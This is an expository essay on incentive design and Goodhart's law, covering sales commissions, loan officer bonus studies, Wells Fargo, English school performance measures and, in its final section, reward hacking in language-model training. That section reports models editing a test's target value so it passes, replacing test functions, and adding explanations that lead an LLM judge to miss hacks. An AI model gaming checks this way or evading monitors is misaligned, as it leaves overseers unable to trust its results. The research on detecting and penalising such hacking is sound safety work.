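Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stated limits make for better accountability than weights do, and their argument applies well beyond machine learning. Anyone can check whether a model or a sales team has met a stated limit, and relaxing the limit is a visible decision. Reducing a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. For example, a sales director who cut the deduction from $28 to $27 would probably not have to explain it to anyone.

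They recommend a condition only for a requirement that no gain elsewhere can outweigh. A weighted sum suits a preference, or a quantity for which nobody can name a sensible threshold. Cancellations at the service firm therefore belong in a weighted sum, because the firm can live with some of them and knows what each one costs. It could pay 5% of each contract's value, which is $50 for one that lasts and minus $15 for one that fails. Careful selling would then earn the salesperson $435 a week and pushing would earn $20, and the scheme would still work if someone found a faster way to push. Forged signatures need a condition, because no number of honest sales should make up for one. Many schemes need both, with conditions for the requirements that nobody may trade away and a weighted sum for everything else.

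### Finding the conditions in advance

Designers can only attach conditions against behaviour they have thought of. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which they imagine how people could game a proposed metric, then improve the metric or add explicit conditions to the reward. The exercise resembles the pre-mortem, popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and tries to explain why. Manheim warns that organisations often do such exercises badly.

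Managers at the service firm might ask the sales staff to imagine that signatures had doubled in a year but the firm had lost money, and to explain how it happened. Somebody would presumably mention pressuring customers. Others might think of splitting one contract into two, signing up relatives, or promising features the service doesn't have. The managers could address split contracts by counting customers instead, and relatives by counting only customers who have paid several bills.

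They should then ask the same question about the conditions. Under the one-year rule, a salesperson could call unhappy customers in the eleventh month and persuade them to wait a few weeks before cancelling. A salesperson close to the 25% gate would have even more reason to do this, because one cancellation could cost them the entire bonus. The firm might check at a later date or keep the exact date from staff.

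The exercise will never produce a complete list, because people with money at stake can keep looking for loopholes after the meeting ends. This is a reason to prefer conditions on results. A rule against evening phone calls blocks one way of pressuring customers, whereas the one-year rule reduces the reward for every method that leaves them with a contract they don't want, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

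### The price of a condition

Conditions on results usually mean waiting. Under the one-year rule, a new salesperson earns no commission for twelve months, and by the time a contract fails, neither party may remember how the sale went. Manheim notes that delayed rewards may motivate people less than immediate ones. Clawback avoids the delay in pay, but it works only if the firm can recover the money. Salespeople may have spent it or left the firm, and one who plans to leave within the year has no reason to worry about clawback. If the firm recovers the $50 on fewer than about 55% of cancelled contracts, pushing becomes the salesperson's better choice again.

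A condition also makes pay harder to predict. Without one, the salesperson can simply multiply signatures by $50. To work out how best to respond to the condition, the salesperson has to know how often each method fails, and the firm itself may not know that until it has a year of records. The salesperson also bears some of the firm's risk, since some carefully signed customers will cancel because they have gone out of business or moved away.

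Every threshold is another number to manipulate, and a rule that varies with circumstances gives people a reason to change the circumstances. Crooks discusses fuel-economy standards in connection with Goodhart's law. The American standards are "attribute-based", meaning that they depend on other characteristics of a vehicle. A vehicle with a larger footprint, the area between its wheels, faces a less demanding standard. Regulators had reasons for this, but a manufacturer can move towards compliance by making a car bigger, which doesn't save fuel.

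Conditions can also specify how people must work. Manheim gives the example of a school that measures the hours teachers spend in the classroom. Teachers then have less reason to plan lessons or consult colleagues, though both make classroom time more effective. The school could require a set amount of each activity, but teachers could then no longer choose what helps most in their own case. An experienced teacher, for example, may need much less planning than a new one. Rules about method are easiest to justify when the result is hard to observe and almost everyone agrees on the right way to do the work, as with checks before surgery.

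Putting a condition on pay does not remove other kinds of pressure on staff. In 2015 the FCA reported indications from whistleblowers and the press that pressure on staff at some firms might have grown after those firms reformed their sales incentives. Managers who still want more signatures can ask for them in meetings as well as pay commission for them.

### When a condition becomes a second target

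In principle, people pursue a target and merely respect a condition, but which is which depends partly on how somebody sets up the problem. Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, gave the example of finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional minimums. A dietitian could equally fix the budget and look for the most nutritious diet it will buy, making nutrition the target and cost the condition. Eilon's *Goals and Constraints in Decision-making* lists turning goals into constraints as one of several ways to optimise for multiple goals, alongside explicit trade-offs.

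The condition matters to a worker only if it affects their choices. A salesperson who doesn't want to pressure anyone, and whose customers cancel 10% of their contracts, can ignore a 25% gate on cancellations. For a colleague at the limit, the cancellation rate is itself a target, because changing it changes the reward. The gate therefore puts a price on quality, but only for people near the limit. Raising the limit from 25% to 26% would be worth about $4 a week to that colleague and would cost the firm about $60.

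A limit may even encourage people to approach it. Manheim passes on an example from Steven Shorrock about limits on airline crews' duty hours. Once airlines had to log these hours, they tried to keep crews as close to the limit as possible. Manheim says crews may now be more overworked than before the measurement began, but gives no figures. The mechanism is plausible wherever longer hours save the employer money and everyone can treat the official limit as acceptable.

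Designers sometimes blur the distinction by adding steps. A firm might pay 60% of the bonus if no more than 25% of contracts fail, 80% if no more than 20% fail, and the full amount if no more than 15% fail. This gives people between the old thresholds a reason to improve. With enough steps, though, the scheme becomes a weighted sum with more complicated rules, and the failure rate becomes a second target for nearly everyone. The firm then has to examine the failure rate as closely as it examined signatures and ask what else could lower the recorded figure, such as making it hard for customers to cancel.

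## Qualified targets in lending, sales and schools

Bank lending is a good test of qualified targets because it becomes clear fairly soon whether a loan will be repaid. Borrowers who default often do so within a year. Four studies have examined how loan officers, who assess applications, respond when their pay depends on what they approve. The conditions on that pay ranged from a review of paperwork to a fine for every bad loan.

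### Pay for volume

In 2005 a large American bank changed how it paid about half of its small-business loan officers in New England. It cut their fixed salary by a fifth and added a bonus based half on the dollars they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of their decisions. The other officers stayed on a fixed salary. Agarwal and Ben-David compared the two groups in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (2014). An officer's group depended only on which of two old personnel computer systems held their records. The groups had also made similar decisions in 2004, so the comparison comes close to a real experiment.

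Officers on the bonus made 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. The bank had hoped the officers would find new customers, but the number of applications hardly changed. Instead, they approved more of the applications they already had and lent more on each. About 17% of their loans were for more than the customer had asked for, compared with 3.5% in the other group.

Defaults within a year rose from 4.2% of loans to 5.2%, an increase of 24%, or 28% after adjusting for differences between officers, industries and months. The average understates how bad the extra loans were. For every 100 loans made on the old terms, there were now 131, and if the first 100 defaulted at the old rate, about 8% of the other 31 must have defaulted.

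On paper the new loans looked no riskier than the old ones. Officers gave nearly twice as much weight to applicants' credit scores and almost none to their own risk ratings, which partly reflected what they had learned by interviewing the applicant. A statistical model fitted to loans from 2004 still predicted defaults on loans made by officers on salary, but it failed for loans made by officers on the bonus, mainly because the 2004 data included few loans that large to such borrowers. The Bank of England's relation for £M3 had failed in much the same way.

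Officers lost the bonus if a later review found unsatisfactory underwriting (the assessment behind a decision to lend) in more than 5% of their approvals. But the review didn't depend on whether borrowers repaid, and reviewers probably found little to object to in applications that looked sound on paper. The bank's risk managers, who tracked defaults monthly, noticed the problem, and the bank ended the scheme early in 2006.

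### Pay that depends on repayment

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015) directly tests conditions on repayment. Cole, Kanz and Klapper asked 206 bank officers in India to judge real applications that a lender had already processed, and their main comparison covers 14,369 decisions. Each session contained six files: four loans that borrowers had repaid on schedule, one that had defaulted and one application the lender had declined. The officers didn't know these proportions, but the mix resembled what they saw at work.

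The payments below are in rupees, and the officers typically earned about 125 rupees an hour in their jobs. The two columns of possible earnings are calculated from these payments, with the declined application counted as a bad loan.

| Scheme | Loan performs / defaults / officer declines | Earned by approving all six | Earned by approving only the four good ones | Share approved | Lender's profit per approved loan |
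|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per approval | 20 / 20 / 0 | 120 | 80 | 84% | $648 |
| Pay only if the loan performs | 20 / 0 / 10 | 80 | 100 | 72% | $693 |
| Penalty for default | 50 / −100 / 0 | 0 | 200 | 69% | $801 |

The earnings columns help explain the results. Under the second scheme, an officer who approved every loan without reading the file earned only 20 rupees less than one with perfect judgement. Under the penalty, the first officer earned nothing and the second earned 200 rupees. Officers facing the penalty read more of each file, even when they had to pay for the information, and they turned down 39% of the loans that went on to default, compared with 28% under the second scheme and 19% under pay per approval.

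After adjustment, the penalty raised profit per approved loan by about $149 to $176 compared with the second scheme. The gap between the first two schemes could be due to chance. Pay per approval earned the lender slightly more per application examined than the second scheme did ($555 against $530), because most applicants were good and cautious officers reject some good applicants too. However, this calculation leaves out applications the lender had originally declined, because nobody knows whether those borrowers would have repaid. Officers paid per approval accepted 71% of them, compared with about half under the other schemes, so the true figure for pay per approval is probably lower.

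Loan officers paid per approval declined 16% of applications, even though they had nothing to gain by declining. They evidently resisted the target out of professional habit, as the scrupulous salespeople did at the service firm.

Cole and colleagues also report that paying officers per approval distorted their judgement of risk. Officers gave each file a risk rating that didn't affect their pay, and these ratings were about 0.15 standard deviations more favourable under pay per approval. The evidence is weak, because the difference falls to 0.006 when the comparison accounts for which officer rated each file.

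Deferred pay and clawbacks, two common additions to such schemes, did less than their supporters might hope. When the researchers paid officers three months later instead of straight away, the penalty no longer led them to buy more information. To imitate a clawback, the researchers gave some officers 200 rupees ($4.50) at the start of the session, which they could lose through bad decisions. This made little difference to profit, and although officers read somewhat more, that could have been chance. A laboratory test with such a small sum can't show how someone would respond to losing a year's bonus, but the result on delay is a concern for any bank that waits to see whether loans perform before it pays its officers.

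### A limit on defaults

Officers in the Indian experiment could only approve or decline loans. In a working bank they can also chase late payers and look for new customers, and a condition may affect those tasks too. Behr, Drexler and colleagues, in *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior*, studied an international bank where 271 officers earned a monthly bonus in proportion to their lending, worth up to 150% of salary. The bank sorted loans into six categories and cancelled an officer's bonus for any category in which more than 3% of the money was in default (at least 30 days overdue).

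Suppose an officer has lent €200,000 in one category and €7,000 of it is in default, a rate of 3.5%. The officer can bring the rate down to 3% by persuading a borrower who owes €1,000 to catch up. Lending a further €33,400 to new borrowers has the same effect, because new loans are rarely overdue in their first month. The new lending also increases the officer's bonus, which depends on volume.

The study compared each officer's behaviour in a category where defaults stood between 1.5% and 3% with the same officer's behaviour that month in a category where defaults were lower. In the category at risk, fewer loans fell into default or more came out of it, which suggests that officers were chasing late payers, though the statistical evidence is modest. Officers also nearly doubled their new lending there, mostly by making larger loans. Officers who had already passed the limit did not detectably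 change their behaviour, perhaps because they knew that the bank moved loans more than 60 days overdue to a special unit, which took them out of the officer's figures anyway.

Enlarging the denominator would have been gaming if officers had lent to anyone who applied, but the loans they made while at risk defaulted no more often than their other loans, even after a year. Behr and colleagues conclude that the contract increased lending without reducing its quality. That is reasonable, but only 1.4% of their monthly observations fall just below the limit. They also compared loans made under the same contract, so they can't show how good the loans would have been under fixed salaries. The bank moved to fixed salaries by the end of 2005 because managers thought the bonus undermined teamwork. After that, officers close to 3% behaved no differently from other officers.

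### A rating that officers could change

Another European bank applied its condition to the loan application. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined 242,011 applications for consumer loans there. An officer typed in facts such as the customer's income and debts, and a computer returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The computer rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off, and the officer couldn't overrule it. Officers earned a fee for each loan made, and later defaults cost them nothing.

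But they could change the data and ask for a new rating. In one case a customer wanted to borrow €4,000, and the officer entered existing debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one step worse than the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and reduced the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, got another rejection, went back to €10,000 and made the loan.

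Some repeated attempts must have been honest corrections. But officers made noticeably more attempts when the first rating fell just short of the cut-off, and when the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the jump in attempts moved to the new cut-off. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a 10–15% higher default rate. Attempts made in quick succession were a worse sign than attempts spread over days. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, estimates that volume pay reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

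The bank had made the problem worse in January 2009 by tightening the cut-off without changing its sales targets, so officers had to find the same number of loans among fewer eligible customers. The bank checked a random sample of documents, but its official records kept only the last attempt for each application. A manager looking at the €4,000 loan would have seen a customer who owed €10,000 and passed the cut-off. A separate risk system stored every attempt, but the bank's risk managers rarely looked at it.

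### Why one condition held

| Condition on the officer's reward | What decided whether the officer met it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5% unsatisfactory underwriting (Agarwal and Ben-David) | A review of approvals | More loans that looked sound on paper, and more defaults |
| No more than 3% in default (Behr and colleagues) | Borrowers' payments | More chasing of late payers, more lending, and no fall in quality near the limit |
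| A rating that passes the cut-off (Berg and colleagues) | Data the officer typed in | Repeated attempts, and more defaults |

The 3% limit held up better largely because officers couldn't type in a payment. A loan left default only when somebody sent the bank money. An officer could dilute the default rate with new loans, but any that defaulted would count against the same limit in later months. Under the rating system, an officer could change the evidence in seconds and faced no penalty if the attempt failed. The officer also had no further stake in the loan once it was made.

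The rating was also a prediction, while the default rate was a result. A bank has to use predictions when it decides whether to lend, but it can wait for results before it pays a bonus. However, a three-month delay in pay removed the Indian officers' extra effort. The bank with the 3% limit partly avoided this problem by basing each month's bonus on the state of the whole portfolio, so an officer's older loans affected that month's bonus.

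No study changed only the kind of condition. The banks also differed in their customers, countries and bonus sizes, so the comparison makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

### British sales schemes

Many firms have attached much weaker conditions to sales pay. The Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, reviewed incentive schemes at 22 British firms and published its final guidance in January 2013. It found that most of the schemes were likely to encourage mis-selling (selling customers products that don't suit them) and that the firms were not managing this risk properly. Pay was often only weakly linked to the quality of sales. At one firm, the first 21 salespeople to reach a target could earn a "super bonus" of £10,000, which put anyone who took time to check whether a product suited the customer at a disadvantage.

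Some firms did set conditions for bonuses, but the conditions were about quantity. Staff had to sell a minimum number of each type of product. A firm might intend such a rule to stop staff from pushing whichever product was easiest to sell. Suppose an adviser has earned a £2,000 bonus on savings accounts and loans but must also sell three insurance policies to collect it. With two policies sold and a day left in the quarter, the third is worth £2,000 to the adviser, whatever its ordinary commission. The adviser is then likely to push insurance on the next customer. The rule makes mis-selling more tempting than ordinary commission would, and it does this for the product the adviser's customers have shown least interest in.

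A quality condition can also be too loose to matter. In December 2013 the FCA fined two banks in the Lloyds group £28 million over their sales incentives. Lloyds TSB checked samples of its advisers' sales, yet it paid monthly bonuses to 229 advisers even though every sale of theirs that it checked was unsuitable or potentially unsuitable. The pressure to sell was so strong that one adviser, close to demotion, sold products to himself, his wife and a colleague to reach his target.

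### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo pressured branch staff to cross-sell by setting targets for the number of accounts and other products they sold. Managers wanted the average household to have eight products. A current account, a savings account, a debit card and online banking could each count as one, so a customer who needed only a current account might represent several missed sales.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, described the results in an order of September 2016. The bank's own analysis found that staff had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers might not have authorised. The larger figure of 3.5 million accounts comes from a wider review in 2017.

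The sales targets most obviously lacked a requirement for proof, from someone other than the employee, that the customer wanted the product. Staff could enrol customers in online banking with invented email addresses, so the customers might never find out. The targets also didn't require customers to use the account for any length of time. An empty new account would have looked suspicious, but staff temporarily moved money into it from the customer's existing account. As with the re-entered loan data, the person who wanted credit for a sale could also produce the evidence for it.

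Customers' complaints were not a reliable safeguard either, because they work best for harm that customers can see. Only about 85,000 of the 1.5 million deposit accounts incurred fees, about $2 million in all, so most customers had no charge to notice. Calling a random sample of new account holders would have tested consent directly, provided the bank took the phone numbers from older records and not from the new application.

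Better conditions on bonuses might still not have been enough, because staff who missed their targets feared for their jobs. Withholding the bonus on a doubtful account does little to deter somebody who is trying to avoid dismissal. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over five years for improper sales practices but kept the targets that had encouraged those practices. It dropped its product sales targets in October 2016, after paying $185 million in penalties and compensation to settle with the regulator and other authorities, and its chief executive resigned that month. In 2018 the Federal Reserve limited the bank's total assets, a restriction that lasted until 2025, and in 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

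### Five good grades

A bank that pays for the wrong thing eventually sees it in its losses, but a school system has no equivalent signal. England has spent three decades revising the number it uses to judge secondary schools. Most pupils take GCSE examinations at 16, usually in eight or more subjects. Until 2017 the grades ran from A* down to G, and employers and colleges generally treated a C as the lowest good grade. The government began publishing each school's results in 1992, and the percentage of pupils with at least five grades of C or better attracted the most attention.

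A school could improve this figure without improving most of its teaching. Raising a pupil from D to C in a fifth subject added one pupil to the total, while raising a pupil from F to E or from B to A added nothing. Head teachers interviewed for *What Gets Measured Gets Done* (Wilson, Croxson and Atkinson, 2006) described giving extra help to pupils on the border between C and D.

The choice of subjects also mattered, because any five counted. Some vocational qualifications counted as several GCSEs. An intermediate GNVQ equalled four good grades, so a pupil who passed it needed only one more C.

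### Pupils near the pass mark

The best evidence that a pass mark redirects teaching comes from Chicago. *Left Behind by Design* (2010), by Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach, examines the city's schools after the No Child Left Behind Act, a 2002 federal law, began to judge schools by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. It compares fifth-graders tested under the new law with fifth-graders from the year before who had similar third-grade scores. Both groups took the same state test, but only the later group's results had serious consequences for schools.

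After the law, pupils in the middle of the range did better in reading and mathematics, but the weakest pupils did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach found a similar pattern after Chicago introduced its own system in 1996. The weakest pupils were so far below the standard that a year of extra help was unlikely to get them to it, so a school that wanted a higher proficiency rate had little reason to give them that help.

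Not all of this was gaming. The pupils in the middle may really have learned more, and a government might choose to give them priority. But few governments would openly choose to leave out the pupils who were furthest behind, and the law was certainly not intended to. Both comparisons use test scores that had consequences for schools, so they are better evidence of where schools directed their effort than of how much pupils learned.

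### Repairs to the English measure

In 2006 the government required the five good grades to include English and mathematics. This removed the easiest way to meet the target, since vocational courses could no longer replace either subject. In 2005 about 57% of pupils had five good grades in any subjects, and about 45% had five that included English and mathematics. By 2010 these figures were about 75% and a little over 50%. The gap had grown from about 12 percentage points to more than 20, so much of the apparent improvement had come from other subjects.

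Schools responded by concentrating on the C/D border in the two compulsory subjects. Many entered pupils for mathematics early, or several times, and kept the best result. Vocational courses could still supply the other three grades. By the government's count, the number of these "equivalent" qualifications awarded in schools rose from 15,000 in 2004 to 575,000 in 2010. Alison Wolf argued in her 2011 review of vocational education that the performance tables were encouraging schools to enter pupils for courses that helped the school more than the pupil.

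The government accepted this. From the 2014 results, it removed most vocational qualifications from the tables, counted each remaining one as a single GCSE, and allowed no more than two of them among the five grades. It also began to count only a pupil's first attempt at an exam, and early entries fell sharply. The share of pupils reaching the standard dropped from 59.2% in 2013 to 53.4% in 2014. Changes to the exams contributed, but pupils are unlikely to have suddenly learned that much less. The drop shows roughly how much the old counting rules had raised the earlier figure.

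Meanwhile ministers had added a second measure, the English Baccalaureate (EBacc), which counted the pupils who earned good grades in English, mathematics, sciences, a language, and history or geography. The share of pupils taking all these subjects rose from about 22% in 2010 to about 40% by 2016 and then hardly moved, though the government wanted 90% by 2025. Schools had responded to the measure, but only as far as they could find language teachers and willing pupils.

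None of these repairs removed the pass mark itself. The measure that replaced five good grades in 2016 did.

### Progress 8

Progress 8 compares each pupil's results in up to eight subjects with the average for pupils across England who had similar test results at the end of primary school. English and mathematics count double, three places are for other EBacc subjects, and three are open to any approved qualification, which makes ten places in all. If a pupil scores 52 points and similar pupils average 47, dividing the difference of 5 by the ten places gives a progress score of +0.5. The school's score is the average of its pupils' scores.

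The number of points for one extra grade shows the effect on a school's priorities. In the first year, the government gave each grade one point more than the one below. In 2017, it changed the points for the old letter grades to align them with the numerical grades (9 to 1) that were replacing them.

| One extra grade in one subject | Can change whether the pupil has five good grades | Points in 2016 | Points in 2017 |
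|---|---|---|---|
| F to E | No | 1 | 0.5 |
| D to C | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| C to B | No | 1 | 1.5 |
| A to A* | No | 1 | 1.5 |

For the first time, raising a pupil from F to E counted as much as raising one from D to C. A year later, it counted half as much as a move from D to C and a third as much as a move from A to A*. The change was technical and temporary, since letter grades were being phased out, but it shows how a scale can give more weight to some pupils' gains even without a pass mark.

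Schools soon found a new weakness in the open places, where the European Computer Driving Licence counted as much as a full GCSE. Some schools taught this qualification in basic office software in a few days, and pupils tended to get much better grades in it than in their other subjects. More than 100,000 pupils took it in 2016. The government removed it from the tables for 2018.

An average also rises when the lowest scores are removed, and this problem is harder to fix. Suppose a school has 200 pupils with an average score of zero, and five of them have scores of −3. If those five leave before the January count in their final year, the average for the other 195 rises to +0.08, although nobody has learned any more. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, found that about 19,000 pupils left their school's roll between January 2016 and January 2017, in the run-up to their final exams, and that about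 half did not reappear at another state school. Some families move or choose to teach their children at home, so these figures don't show how many pupils the schools pushed out. In 2018 the government limited how far a single very low score could pull down a school's average, which reduced but didn't remove the incentive to push out such a pupil.

Progress 8 also depends on the earlier tests. The government cancelled the primary school tests of 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, so pupils who took their GCSEs in 2025 and 2026 had no earlier scores to compare with. It decided not to publish Progress 8 scores for those two years and did not replace them with another progress measure. The tables kept other figures, including the share of pupils with a grade 5 or better in both English and mathematics, a pass-mark measure they had also published alongside Progress 8.

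In November 2025 a curriculum review led by Becky Francis recommended abolishing the EBacc measures, which it thought had restricted pupils' choices, and keeping Progress 8 largely as it was. The government agreed to drop the EBacc but went further than the review on Progress 8, proposing to reserve places for science and for a broader mix of humanities, languages and creative subjects. This would give schools less freedom to fill open places with whatever scores best, but also less freedom to choose what suits a particular pupil.

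### Does repair converge?

Thirty years of repairs seem to have converged, in that schools could gain less from each new form of easy qualification. Under the original measure, a GNVQ could supply four of the five grades a pupil needed. After 2014, all vocational courses together could supply only two of the five. The computer licence filled one place in ten. The government also responded faster, removing the licence about two years after entries soared, whereas vocational equivalents had multiplied for most of a decade.

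The limits on vocational courses addressed only that kind of trick and did nothing to discourage schools from removing weak pupils. When schools were judged by how many pupils got five good grades, a pupil with no hope of passing counted as one failure, however badly he did. Progress 8 averages scores across all pupils, so his very low score could cancel out the good results of several classmates. The change gave schools a reason to teach him, but also a stronger reason to remove him.

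Some revisions were made because the goal had changed, not to repair the measure. The EBacc reflected one government's view that more pupils should study languages and history, and its abolition reflects another's view that they should have more choice. A measure should change when its goal does. But both kinds of revision give a school new rules, which may reward different subjects from the ones it has just hired people to teach. Every revision also makes results harder to compare over time, so it is harder to tell whether the last one helped.

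The banks had better evidence than England's government. When the New England bank's officers lowered their standards, its risk managers could see the defaults within a year, without relying on the officers' bonus figures. The government could see that entries for the computer licence had soared, and it could judge that a few days' work wasn't worth a GCSE. But it had much less evidence of whether higher English and mathematics grades meant that pupils could read and calculate better, because it relied mainly on the same exam results it was using to judge the schools.

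## Conditions on rewards in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is a target, like a school's pass rate, but a model can learn a shortcut within a hundred training steps, whereas English schools took years to shift to easy qualifications.

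In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models number puzzles as small programming jobs. One puzzle asked for 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each once. After several failed attempts, a model found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 makes 175 and changed the target in the file from 57 to 175, so the test passed. This is reward hacking, because the model got the reward without solving the problem. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) put such tampering at the top of a scale that starts with padding and flattery.

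### Writing the condition into the reward

The simplest qualified target is the product T × (1 − H), where T is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and H is 1 if a detector finds a hack and 0 otherwise. It rewards a pass only if the detector finds no hack. Products work well for yes-or-no conditions but less well for graded scores. If a designer multiplies accuracy by clarity, raising accuracy by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward when clarity is 0.9 but only 0.01 when clarity is 0.1, so a model that is bad at both gets little reward for improving either one alone. *AP-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reconstructing impaired speech, avoids this by adding the logarithm of one score to the other.

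A second form, T − pH, subtracts a penalty. When p is 1, this gives the same reward as the product for any attempt that passes, and a larger p gives a detected hack a lower reward than an honest failure. A floor on the reward can undo this. An example in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) deducts 0.3 for going round in circles and 0.5 for leaving out the required answer format, but the total never falls below zero. An attempt with 0.4 of partial credit and both faults loses only 0.4, not the full 0.8.

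The third form is a constraint. The designer asks for as many passes as possible while the share of hacks, h, stays at or below a limit ε. Training rewards T − λH and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(h − ε)),

where α sets the size of the steps. With a limit of 5% and α = 2, a hack rate of 25% raises λ by 0.4, and a rate of 3% lowers it by 0.04. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare λ to a thermostat. It works like the adjustable weight that Ramirez and colleagues used in their classification problem. (A limit of zero would let λ rise but never fall.)

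### When hacking pays

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability s and earns a reward of 1, while a hack always passes and earns the same reward. A detector catches a hack with probability d, and the model then loses p. A hack therefore earns 1 − dp on average, which is more than an honest attempt earns when 1 − dp is greater than s. The table uses s = 0.4 and d = 0.5, and also includes a model that tries honestly and hacks only when it is stuck.

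| Average reward | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always hack | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hack only when stuck | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Honest work earns more than constant hacking only if the penalty exceeds (1 − s)/d, which is 1.2 here, so a penalty of 1 is too small and 1.5 is enough. If the reward can't fall below zero, the penalty can't take away more than the 1 that the hack earned, so it can't deter hacking with this detector. A model that knows when it is stuck is harder to deter, because an honest failure earns nothing and any hack with an expected reward above zero earns more. Deterring it requires dp to be at least 1, however good the model is at the task.

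A condition works best when the model can usually do the task honestly. If the model solves 80% of the problems, any penalty above 0.4 makes honesty a better strategy than constant hacking, and the model lacks an honest solution only a fifth of the time. If it solves 10%, the penalty has to exceed 1.8. Staff at Wells Fargo were in a similar position because their targets were well beyond what many customers needed.

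In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems that it could pass by replacing the function that ran the tests. When the model could solve about 20% of the problems at the start, it learned to hack in every training run without a monitor. When the problems were easier and it could already solve 49% of them, it learned to hack in 60% of runs.

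False alarms reduce the benefit of a penalty. If the detector also flags 10% of honest attempts, a penalty of 1.5 lowers their average reward to 0.25, the same as for a hack. Wong and colleagues made a similar calculation for a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, passing the tests earned 3, and being flagged subtracted 3. A hack therefore earned an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

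The simulated monitor made its mistakes at random, so the model had no pattern to exploit. Real monitors with similar or better accuracy at the start did worse, because d fell during training. When a language model acted as judge, the share of hacks that came with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and such explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss the hack. (Researchers can keep another detector out of training so that it stays informative.)

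Raising p doesn't solve this. Weak penalties didn't stop hacking, but strong ones made avoiding the monitor the main way to earn reward. Under the strongest version, which doubled the penalty and scaled it to the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs produced a model whose answers were almost all wrong.

### Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues designed their puzzles so they could measure hacking exactly. The model receives two files and can edit both. One contains the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and the other contains the test. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. The researchers separately check the answer against the original puzzle and count a hack whenever the test passes but the answer is wrong.

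Developers often train a model on worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. O4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these. Two of eight models learned to hack without seeing any of the examples. Several others began to hack only after training on them, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eventually hacked on up to 96% of puzzles.

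The researchers tried several remedies on that model. The penalty changed the reward to:

- 1 if the test passes and the answer is right;
- 1 − p if the test passes and the answer is wrong;
- 0 if the test fails.

They set p at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They also tried removing the cheating examples before training, warning the model not to tamper, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model to use the loophole during training and dropping that instruction afterwards.

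| Remedy | Hacking | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Below 20%, and lower with larger penalties | Recovered and kept improving |
| Filtering out cheating examples | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none once the instruction was gone | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Mild warning | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict warning | Below 20% | Fell to zero |

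The penalty worked surprisingly well, given that even at p = 0.75 a hack earned 0.25 and an honest failure earned nothing. The training method, GRPO, probably helped because it compares several attempts at the same puzzle. If most of the other attempts solve the puzzle and earn 1, a hack that earns 0.25 counts as a poor attempt. If no attempt solves the puzzle, the hack still scores highest.

The effect carried over to two collections of ordinary programming problems, where Khalifa and colleagues found less hacking with larger penalties. On HumanEval, the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests dropped from 0.38 to 0.15. On LeetCode, it started at 0.14 and ended at 0.03. Another language model decided which solutions were cheats, in moderate to substantial agreement with human reviewers. On these tasks, models typically wrote the answers to the visible tests into their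 code instead of rewriting the test itself, so penalizing one kind of cheating apparently reduced another. Hacking on HumanEval was still well above the 0.03 the model had shown before any of this training.

### Limits on reward models

There is usually no test for whether a chatbot's answer is good, so developers ask people to compare answers, train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. This risks the extremal failure described earlier, in which a score keeps rising after it stops tracking quality.

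Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, put the condition on the score itself. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either score alone, a separate measure of quality rose and then fell. They called the score at which quality peaked a *proxy point*. The proxy points shifted when they considered both scores together, because the scores were correlated.

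Their best method kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while bringing each score to its proxy point. Each score had its own multiplier, which could turn negative and push an excessive score back down. This is like the service firm paying no commission beyond ten signatures a week, the most that careful selling can produce. The method did better than fixed weights tuned with the same number of runs, and held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the proxy points 10% too low made quality level off early, and 10% too high let the scores rise past the point of usefulness. The quality measure was an average of other automatic text scores, so the experiment can't show that people would have preferred the results.

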